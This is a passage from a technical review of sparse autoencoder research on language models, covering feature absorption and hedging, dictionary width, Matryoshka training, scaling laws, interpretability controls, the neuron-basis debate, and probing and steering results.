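It is harder to notice when a latent that seems to have a clear meaning fails to activate on some examples. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words starting with "s" that was silent on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction, a problem they named absorption. That component was about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had little effect once the researchers had deleted the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

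Absorption lowers the training loss. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" always contains both. Chanin and colleagues considered SAEs with

encoder rows f₁ − δf₂ and f₂

decoder directions f₁ and f₂ + δf₁

where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", the two activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

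(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, both for "short" and for other words starting with "s". But the L1 norm on "short" is 2 − δ, so training favours a larger δ.

The proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer than 1, which most recipes forbid. Rescaling it to length 1 multiplies its activation by √(1 + δ²). The saving is then smaller, but it does not disappear:

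| δ | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | L1 norm | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

Each step towards absorption lowers an L1 penalty, but only full absorption lowers a penalty on the number of active latents. In a TopK SAE, full absorption frees one of the k active slots for another latent.

The broad feature's latent can weaken even without a strict hierarchy. In one artificial test, the narrow feature occurred without the broad one in about 5% of cases, and the broad feature's latent still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

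Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it excludes cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed direction. However, it covers only first-letter spelling, which may be especially prone to absorption because every word has a first letter.

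### Hedging

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes latents to mix correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature also includes part of the other.

In one artificial test, f₁ occurred alone on 20% of inputs and together with f₂ on 5%, and the SAE had a single latent. Ignoring biases, a latent that represents only f₁ leaves an average squared error of 0.050. The best possible direction has an f₂ component 0.24 times as large as its f₁ component, which reduces the error to 0.038. The trained latent was close to this, with an f₂ component about a quarter as large as its f₁ component. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent had a negative f₂ component. When they were independent, the latent represented only f₁, and the decoder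 bias absorbed the average amount of f₂.

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, so a stronger sparsity penalty does not generally remove it. Setting L0 too low mixes features in a similar way, even when the dictionary has enough latents.

To look for hedging in language model SAEs, the researchers took trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, added 64 more, and continued training. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with SAEs trained for equally long without the addition, and subtracted the movement along random directions. The remaining movement was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and never reached zero. In one SAE, a new latent for web page stylesheets took part of its direction from an existing latent for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to them.

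These measurements are harder to interpret than the artificial tests. Adding 64 latents enlarges the smallest dictionary by half and the largest by 0.1%, which could explain part of the trend. Random directions are also a weak baseline, since trained directions probably lie where activations vary most. It is therefore uncertain whether the widest SAEs hedge as little as measured.

### Stitching dictionaries together

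In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths by moving latents between them. They used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope.

Small dictionaries miss some features altogether. Adding a latent from a larger GPT-2 SAE to a smaller one usually reduced reconstruction error if no latent in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it. A latent with no match this close is called novel. If there was a close match, adding the latent usually increased the error because the SAE then represented the same information twice, so the new latent had to replace the old one. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

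Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which suggests that they were combinations of those smaller-SAE latents. For example, an SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, but it then needs two active latents to represent a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, it needs only one.

To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts including science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital "E". Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini chose the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

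Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. This is well supported for the SAEs they tested, but it doesn't rule out that another SAE could find such a set. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts it found do not fully account for the latents. Absorption would also produce decomposable latents, since a latent for "short" that has absorbed "starts with S" contains both directions. All eight GPT-2 SAEs also had an L0 between 35 and 44, so they cover only a narrow range of sparsity.

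### The atomic-feature theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set of features may exist after all. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of features from one list, which they call atoms. They then prove that, with a suitable L0, a dictionary of m latents recovers every atom whose frequency p satisfies

p ≥ C × T(m)

Here C is a constant and T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. Widening the dictionary lowers T(m), so the dictionary recovers more atoms, in order from most to least common.

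The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows with the cube root of the dictionary width m, so a dictionary 32 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only about three times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

The basic theorem excludes hierarchies, but a second one covers families in which a narrow feature implies a broad one. It predicts that a large enough SAE has a latent for each feature that is active exactly when that feature is present. A broad latent that splits as the dictionary grows should therefore return in a still larger dictionary.

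Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. The next table shows how often the latent for "starts with a" in the Gemini embedding model was active on inputs starting with each of four pairs of letters.

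| Latents | k | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The broad latent breaks up and then returns, as the theory predicts. But k also rises in the last row, and when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest, the dip disappeared. Splitting in this example therefore came mostly from too low an L0, and widening the dictionary without raising L0 might not reverse it. The finding that many latents persist across widths still held with k fixed at 128.

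Peng and colleagues' measurements are compatible with most of Leask and colleagues' results. Both groups found that small dictionaries are incomplete and that many of their latents have close matches in larger ones. The 70% figure covers about 2,900 latents and doesn't show what the other 128,000 or so in the largest SAE represent. Leask and colleagues decomposed latents from a wide SAE into parts that resembled a narrow SAE's latents, whereas Peng and colleagues decomposed latents from narrow SAEs into those of a wide one. For example, a narrow SAE's latent for "transform" split into latents for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. Neither decomposition alone shows which latents are more basic.

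Nobody has yet shown the same pattern in the residual stream, though Peng and colleagues call testing it there a natural next step. An embedding summarises a whole text, while the residual stream has a vector for every token and carries information for predicting the next one. It also has massive activations that distort SAE training. The available evidence is less encouraging, since Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents had more absorption than those with 16,000. A proper test would train SAEs of several widths on one layer, both with L0 fixed and with L0 rising with width, and check whether small-dictionary latents persist and whether a latent like "starts with S" fires on the words it had missed. Each SAE should have its own random seed, so that matches between latents cannot come from shared starting weights.

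### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka SAEs deal with absorption through the loss instead. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and require several nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own:

loss = sum over m in M of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

The reconstruction x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. For Gemma-2-2B, M contained 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The full loss also includes the AuxK term.

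Suppose the smallest part of the dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", this part reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2, compared with 1 if the latent is active. Absorption therefore raises this part's loss, even though the full dictionary can reconstruct the word perfectly.

The table compares Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, both with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, on the residual stream at layer 12.

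| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Bussmann and colleagues found that on most SAEBench measures, Matryoshka SAEs kept their scores or improved as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse. The difference in absorption is too large to plausibly be noise. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train and had slightly worse reconstruction, but at higher L0 the language model's loss was similar whether a Matryoshka SAE or the comparison SAE was spliced in.

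The drawback of Matryoshka SAEs is hedging, because the smallest nested part is a narrow SAE. *Feature Hedging* describes a compromise in which the smaller parts get less weight in the loss. It used five parts, each weighted 0.75 times as much as the next larger one, so the smallest had about a third of the full weight. These SAEs did better on sparse probing and splitting than either standard Matryoshka or ordinary SAEs, but no single weight can cancel absorption and hedging for every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee the same latents in every training run.

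Peng and colleagues suggest that large SAEs with a suitable L0 may reduce the need for such designs. For the residual stream, the direct evidence for Matryoshka training is much stronger.

### Scaling laws and their limits

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues fitted the squared error of TopK SAEs with a formula of the form

error = A n^(−a) + E

where n is the number of latents and E is an error that no amount of widening removes. A, a and E all depend on k. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, the relationship holds only when k is small compared with the model's dimension. Larger language models also need more latents to reach the same error.

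Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs show diminishing returns as dictionary width increases. Leask and colleagues trained these SAEs with an L1 penalty, so Gao and colleagues' fitted values do not apply to them.

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Fall from previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
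| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

Without E, every doubling of width would reduce the error by the same percentage. But all eight SAEs trained on 300 million tokens, and wider SAEs need more, so undertraining may explain part of the slowdown.

An SAE's error can fall smoothly as its dictionary widens, even if it isn't finding new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many latents to assign to each feature. If every feature is a single direction, the best choice is one latent for each of the most common features, so a wider SAE finds more features. If a feature is a manifold, like the loop for days of the week, a wider SAE can keep reducing its error by covering that manifold with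 more latents.

In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1 + α)), and n latents reduce the error on one feature to n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents N. If β is smaller, it grows as

N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. The error follows a power law in both cases, so a scaling curve alone is not enough to distinguish them.

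Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real SAEs. On artificial hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. On more realistic data, where the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the error stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. An SAE that covers a manifold densely should have many nearly identical decoder directions, but the Gemma Scope SAEs they checked had few. In some, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. In an SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful share of latents had a very similar neighbour, though these may be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

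They also tried to estimate α from how often latents are active in two Gemma Scope SAEs. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they interpret as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives the slope as −(1 + α), so α would be −0.26 and −0.43. A negative α would mean that wider SAEs keep finding new features at a steady rate. However, latent frequencies may not reflect feature frequencies well because of absorption and splitting. Slopes this shallow would also weaken Peng and colleagues' guarantee, because so many features would have similar frequencies. The combined frequency of features outside the dictionary would stay high, and few atoms would be common enough to exceed the threshold.

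## Whether latents are more interpretable than controls

A label such as "starts with S" is useful only if a person can tell what the latent responds to. Early papers supported such labels by showing that latents received higher interpretability ratings than neurons and random directions. Later controls weakened this evidence, because SAEs with partly random directions do almost as well on some of the same tests. The gap is clearer when the directions are completely random, or when the test measures how latents affect the model's output.

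### The 2023 ratings

Bricken and colleagues compared latents with the neurons of the MLP layer they came from. Latents scored higher in both human and automated ratings. Nick Cammarata notes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the human rubric went up to 14 points and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

In one automated test of effects on the model's output, a language model was given a description of a latent or neuron and had to pick the next tokens it makes more likely from a list in which half the tokens were random. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. This is stronger evidence than a description of the input, since SAE training uses no information about what later parts of the model do with a latent.

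The residual stream has no neurons, so Cunningham and colleagues compared the SAE with random directions, coordinate axes, principal components and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are least like a bell curve. ICA was the most interpretable of these baselines, and by layer 4 of Pythia-70M it was about level with the SAE, although it was fitted to less data (about 4 million activations). Dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as wider ones.

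The scores were modest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

### How automated scoring works

Cunningham and colleagues scored each latent in four steps:

1. Run the language model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens and record the latent's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and ask for a description.
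3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ask it to predict the activation on each token of five other high-scoring fragments and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Newer versions of the test are often simpler. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a description of a latent and 100 passages, half of which activated it, and counted how often the model correctly classified a passage as activating the latent or not.

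A balanced test of this kind can make a vague description look precise. Suppose a latent is active in 1% of passages, and its description fits 90% of those passages and 10% of all others. The description scores 0.90 on the test, but in ordinary text only about 8% of the passages that fit it would activate the latent. Cunningham and colleagues checked for a similar problem by scoring on random fragments alone, and all the scores fell significantly, though the latents still beat the baselines.

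A high score also doesn't show that the language model uses the latent, because the test involves only the text and the activations. The residual stream still contains the embedding of the current token, so a latent that activates on the word "span" could score almost perfectly even if no later layer used that direction.

Researchers have to change a latent and watch the output to show that the model uses it. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was to make "s" less likely as the next token. They also changed which name the model predicted after text like "Alice gave a snack to". This took fewer edits with SAE latents than with principal components, but the advantage disappeared when they trained the autoencoder without a sparsity penalty.

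### Nanda's reimplementation

Neel Nanda tested the Anthropic result on another one-layer model in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. The SAE had 16,384 latents for 2,048 MLP neurons and was trained on 2 billion tokens. Nanda looked at the first eight latents that were not extremely rare, and six seemed interpretable. One was active on headlines in title case, and another on phrases like "and I". With only eight latents, the true share of interpretable latents could be from about 35% to 97%. The result confirms that interpretable latents are easy to find, but Nanda reports no ratings of neurons, so it does not replicate the comparison between latents and neurons.

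The extremely rare latents described earlier, nearly all with the same encoder direction, made up about 60% of Nanda's dictionary. In Bricken and colleagues' main SAE, only 11% of latents were dead or that rare. Removing Nanda's rare latents lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. On one input, 95% of them fired together. An SAE trained with another seed had a cluster with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.96).

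Nanda guessed from this that the direction reflected something real in the language model, but could not work out what it meant. A commenter suggested that these latents were dying, and that training was pushing each of them towards the direction that makes it fire as rarely as possible, which is similar for all of them. Nanda found this persuasive. It would also explain why forbidding the shared direction only produced a new cluster with a different shared direction. If the commenter is right, a direction can recur across seeds without representing any concept.

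The size of the cluster may not be typical, because Nanda reset rare latents to ordinary random weights instead of using Anthropic's more careful resampling, and a bug let the lengths of the decoder directions drift.

### Language models with random weights

An SAE trained on a transformer with random weights makes a good control because the transformer has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who still found interpretable latents in such SAEs. The usual average scores were often not enough to tell whether an SAE had learned features that the model computes, although some latents from trained models clearly came from learned computation.

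There are two possible explanations for why an SAE can find readable latents in a language model that hasn't learned anything. Text may already consist of many sparse features, which random layers mostly preserve, or random layers may create some of this sparse structure themselves.

Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control in 2023, shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and training a new SAE on its activations. Many of the SAE's latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

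These results are compatible. Automated scoring works well on a latent for a single token such as "span", so a dictionary full of such latents can get a high average score. The random model lacked latents for broader concepts, which an average score does not count separately. Reporting how many different tokens each latent responds to would therefore help. Tests of a latent's effect on the output should also distinguish trained models from random ones, because the later layers of a random model have not learned to use the latent's direction.

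### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random instead. They first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data, where TopK recovered 43% of the features and three other designs recovered only 7–9%. The conditions were favourable in some ways, since the SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were features and their L0 matched the average number of features in a vector, which was 20. The most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000.

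The data was also crowded, with 20 features present at a time in only 100 dimensions. Active features probably interfere less in an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, where the activations have 2,304 dimensions. But crowding cannot be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered nearly every feature when all were equally common.

For real activations, the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

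- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing is the accuracy of classifiers that use one latent, and editing is the combined score on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed while others are preserved.

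| Model and layer | Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| | Probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| | Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | Explained variance | 0.887 | 0.812 | 0.555 | 0.562 |
| | Probing | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.722 |
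| | Editing | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | Explained variance | 0.805 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.424 |
| | Probing | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| | Editing | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.492 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but their headline comparison combines scores from two baselines. The scores for explained variance (0.79, against 0.85 for fully trained SAEs), automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing score (0.69 against 0.72) comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline did this well on every measure. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

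The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two designs are equally good. Gaps were also larger for classifiers with five latents than for those with one. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE reached 0.849, the frozen decoder 0.797 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.723.

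The editing scores for the other two layers provide little evidence about any of these SAEs, because they are all close to 0.5, which is roughly what an edit that does nothing would score. Such an edit gets about 0 for changing the fact and about 1 for preserving the others, and the two are averaged. One frozen JumpReLU SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. Only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is informative, and the frozen decoder is clearly worse than the trained one there.

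Freezing the decoder is also a mild restriction for two of the four measures, automated interpretability and probing. Chanin's test with shuffled decoder directions showed that these measures use only the encoder, which is still trained when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder is a better control for them. The SAE with a frozen encoder does badly on interpretability, but its probing accuracy is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with any given concept, so a good classifier based on the single best latent does not show that the SAE learned the concept.

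### How random a soft-frozen decoder still is

A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is at right angles to r and training can choose it freely. If u is the direction of some feature, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and even the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a great deal.

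Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This shows that soft-frozen latents almost never match a feature closely. But a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature can still respond to it and push the model in roughly the right direction. Across several such latents, the random parts also tend to cancel while the learned parts add up.

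The researchers also tried stricter limits on the BatchTopK SAE at layer 12. The last row of the table gives results for a frozen decoder whose directions are drawn uniformly at random, as in the soft-frozen runs. The frozen decoder in the previous table explains more variance because its random directions follow the covariance of real activations, so it uses some information about the data.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
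|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Even a learned part of 0.31 recovers most of the loss in explained variance and editing. These scores therefore depend on learned directions, but they differ little between a rough approximation and an accurate one. Probing scores barely change across the four restricted SAEs.

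Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs work in a similar way, making small adjustments to random directions. In one JumpReLU run, most decoder directions were still close to where they started after 5% of training, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They show this only for the first 10% of training.

Comparisons between seeds suggest that many directions move much further by the end of training. Two soft-frozen latents that learn the same feature from unrelated starting points have a cosine of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match. Yet Gerasimov and colleagues found that 56% of latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had a match in nearly every other run. Their SAEs used TopK and a smaller dictionary, so the comparison is not exact. Still, checking whether latents recur across seeds should help distinguish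 trained SAEs from soft-frozen ones.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. The frozen decoder and frozen encoder are better controls for whether an SAE has learned anything, while the soft-frozen decoder tests whether an SAE needs accurate directions to score well on a measure.

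### The case for neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to understand than the ratings in the 2023 comparison suggested. Cammarata, at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the open language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The exact shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one function.

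Cammarata argues that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons extending a concept to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only in its final form might think its inputs were unrelated.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the tested neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which let a judge model tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was strongly active, predicted activations also recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing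 it. The 73% is better evidence, because the 95% comes from the same kind of test on which a vague description can score well.

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of only what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the token "John" more likely both when a prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, even though these inputs look unrelated. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

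Descriptions based only on inputs may therefore have made neurons look worse than they are. The poor ratings from 2023 also came from a one-layer model, while the new results come from much larger ones. But none of these figures is a direct comparison with SAE latents, because the models, scoring and treatment of weak activations all differ.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay amounts to little more than a hunch, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026). The sparsity result depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% for Tigges and colleagues. In absolute terms, the largest needed about 20 times as many neurons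 as the smallest.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Even if MLP neurons are as interpretable as these researchers argue, they don't directly replace a dictionary for the residual stream. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also by Shone and Dunlap, each neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation. A layer's neurons therefore describe only what its MLP adds, while the stream holds the sum of everything added so far. If 320 neurons per layer matter on each token, as in Tigges and colleagues' experiment, then after 12 layers the sum has 3,840 neuron terms, and the attention outputs still have to be described separately. A residual stream SAE typically describes the same vector with 50 to 160 latents, though less accurately.

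MLP neurons could be free of superposition even if the residual stream is not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this is likely in a well-trained model with little spare capacity, because compression is far more necessary in the stream and superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If so, the success of neurons on MLP layers is weak evidence about whether SAEs are necessary on the stream.

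SAE latents also do not simply reproduce individual neurons. In Nanda's SAE, which was trained on MLP activations, about 92% of latents drew on many neurons, excluding extremely rare latents. Of the rest, 4% mostly matched a single neuron and 4% mostly matched a group of two to ten.

Shone and Dunlap also found that the vector a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This suggests a direct test. Researchers could train a residual stream SAE with its decoder directions frozen at the output vectors of the model's neurons, then compare it with two SAEs of the same width and L0, one with a random frozen decoder and one with a fully trained decoder.

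## Whether latents help to detect and steer behaviour

If latents match a model's concepts, they should help with practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests or changing what a model writes about. In the largest tests, SAEs did worse at both tasks than simple methods that start from labelled examples or a prompt. Choosing latents more carefully narrows the gap in steering. A better argument for SAEs is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, but few of those uses have been tested against a strong baseline.

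### Detecting a known concept

Researchers usually detect a concept with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates of an activation. An SAE probe uses the activations of a few latents instead. Researchers hoped this would help when labels are scarce or unreliable, since each latent should already stand for one concept.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents improve detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and trained classifiers, called SAE probes, on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then chose again with SAE probes among the options and compared the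 two choices on test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the validation step picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced classes or with wrong labels. They often did worse than a linear probe when the test examples differed from the training examples. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

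Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. This fell to 8.7% when the baselines included a linear probe that also used the whole text. These percentages would fit 9, 1 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so they depend on few cases, but they show how a weak baseline can make an SAE look better than it is. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the findings "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months before.

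Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth, detecting whether a user intends harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on datasets with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round safety training) that were absent from the training data. The linear probe scored above 0.999 even on this test. No single latent could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it generalized less well than the linear probe to the new prompts.

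Fine-tuning the SAEs on real chat conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and training them from scratch on chat did no better. The reconstructions also lost some information. On the new prompts, a linear probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations, and fine-tuning only reduced this difference to 0.039.

Newer SAE designs have not clearly changed the result. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, from the 2023 ReLU SAE to Matryoshka SAEs, and found a slight upward trend in performance that was not statistically significant. A higher L0 helped, while width made little difference. The comparison with linear probes would be worth repeating with Naihin and Stambler's encoder, which greatly improved single-latent accuracy.

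### Steering by raising a latent

Steering means changing a model's activations as it writes in order to change the text. The best-known example comes from Templeton and colleagues, who found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. With that latent held at a high value, the model brought the bridge into its answers and even described itself as the bridge. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure, called clamping:

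1. Encode the activation x and record the reconstruction error, x − x̂.
2. Set the chosen latent's activation to a fixed value α.
3. Decode, then add the error back.

The other latents and the error stay the same, so the result is

x_new = x + (α − f)d

where f is the latent's original activation and d its decoder direction. If f is 3 and α is 10, clamping adds 7d. Adding the error back means that a poor reconstruction does not itself damage the model. The Claude experiments showed that a latent can have a large and recognisable effect, but they did not compare it with simply asking the model to talk about bridges.

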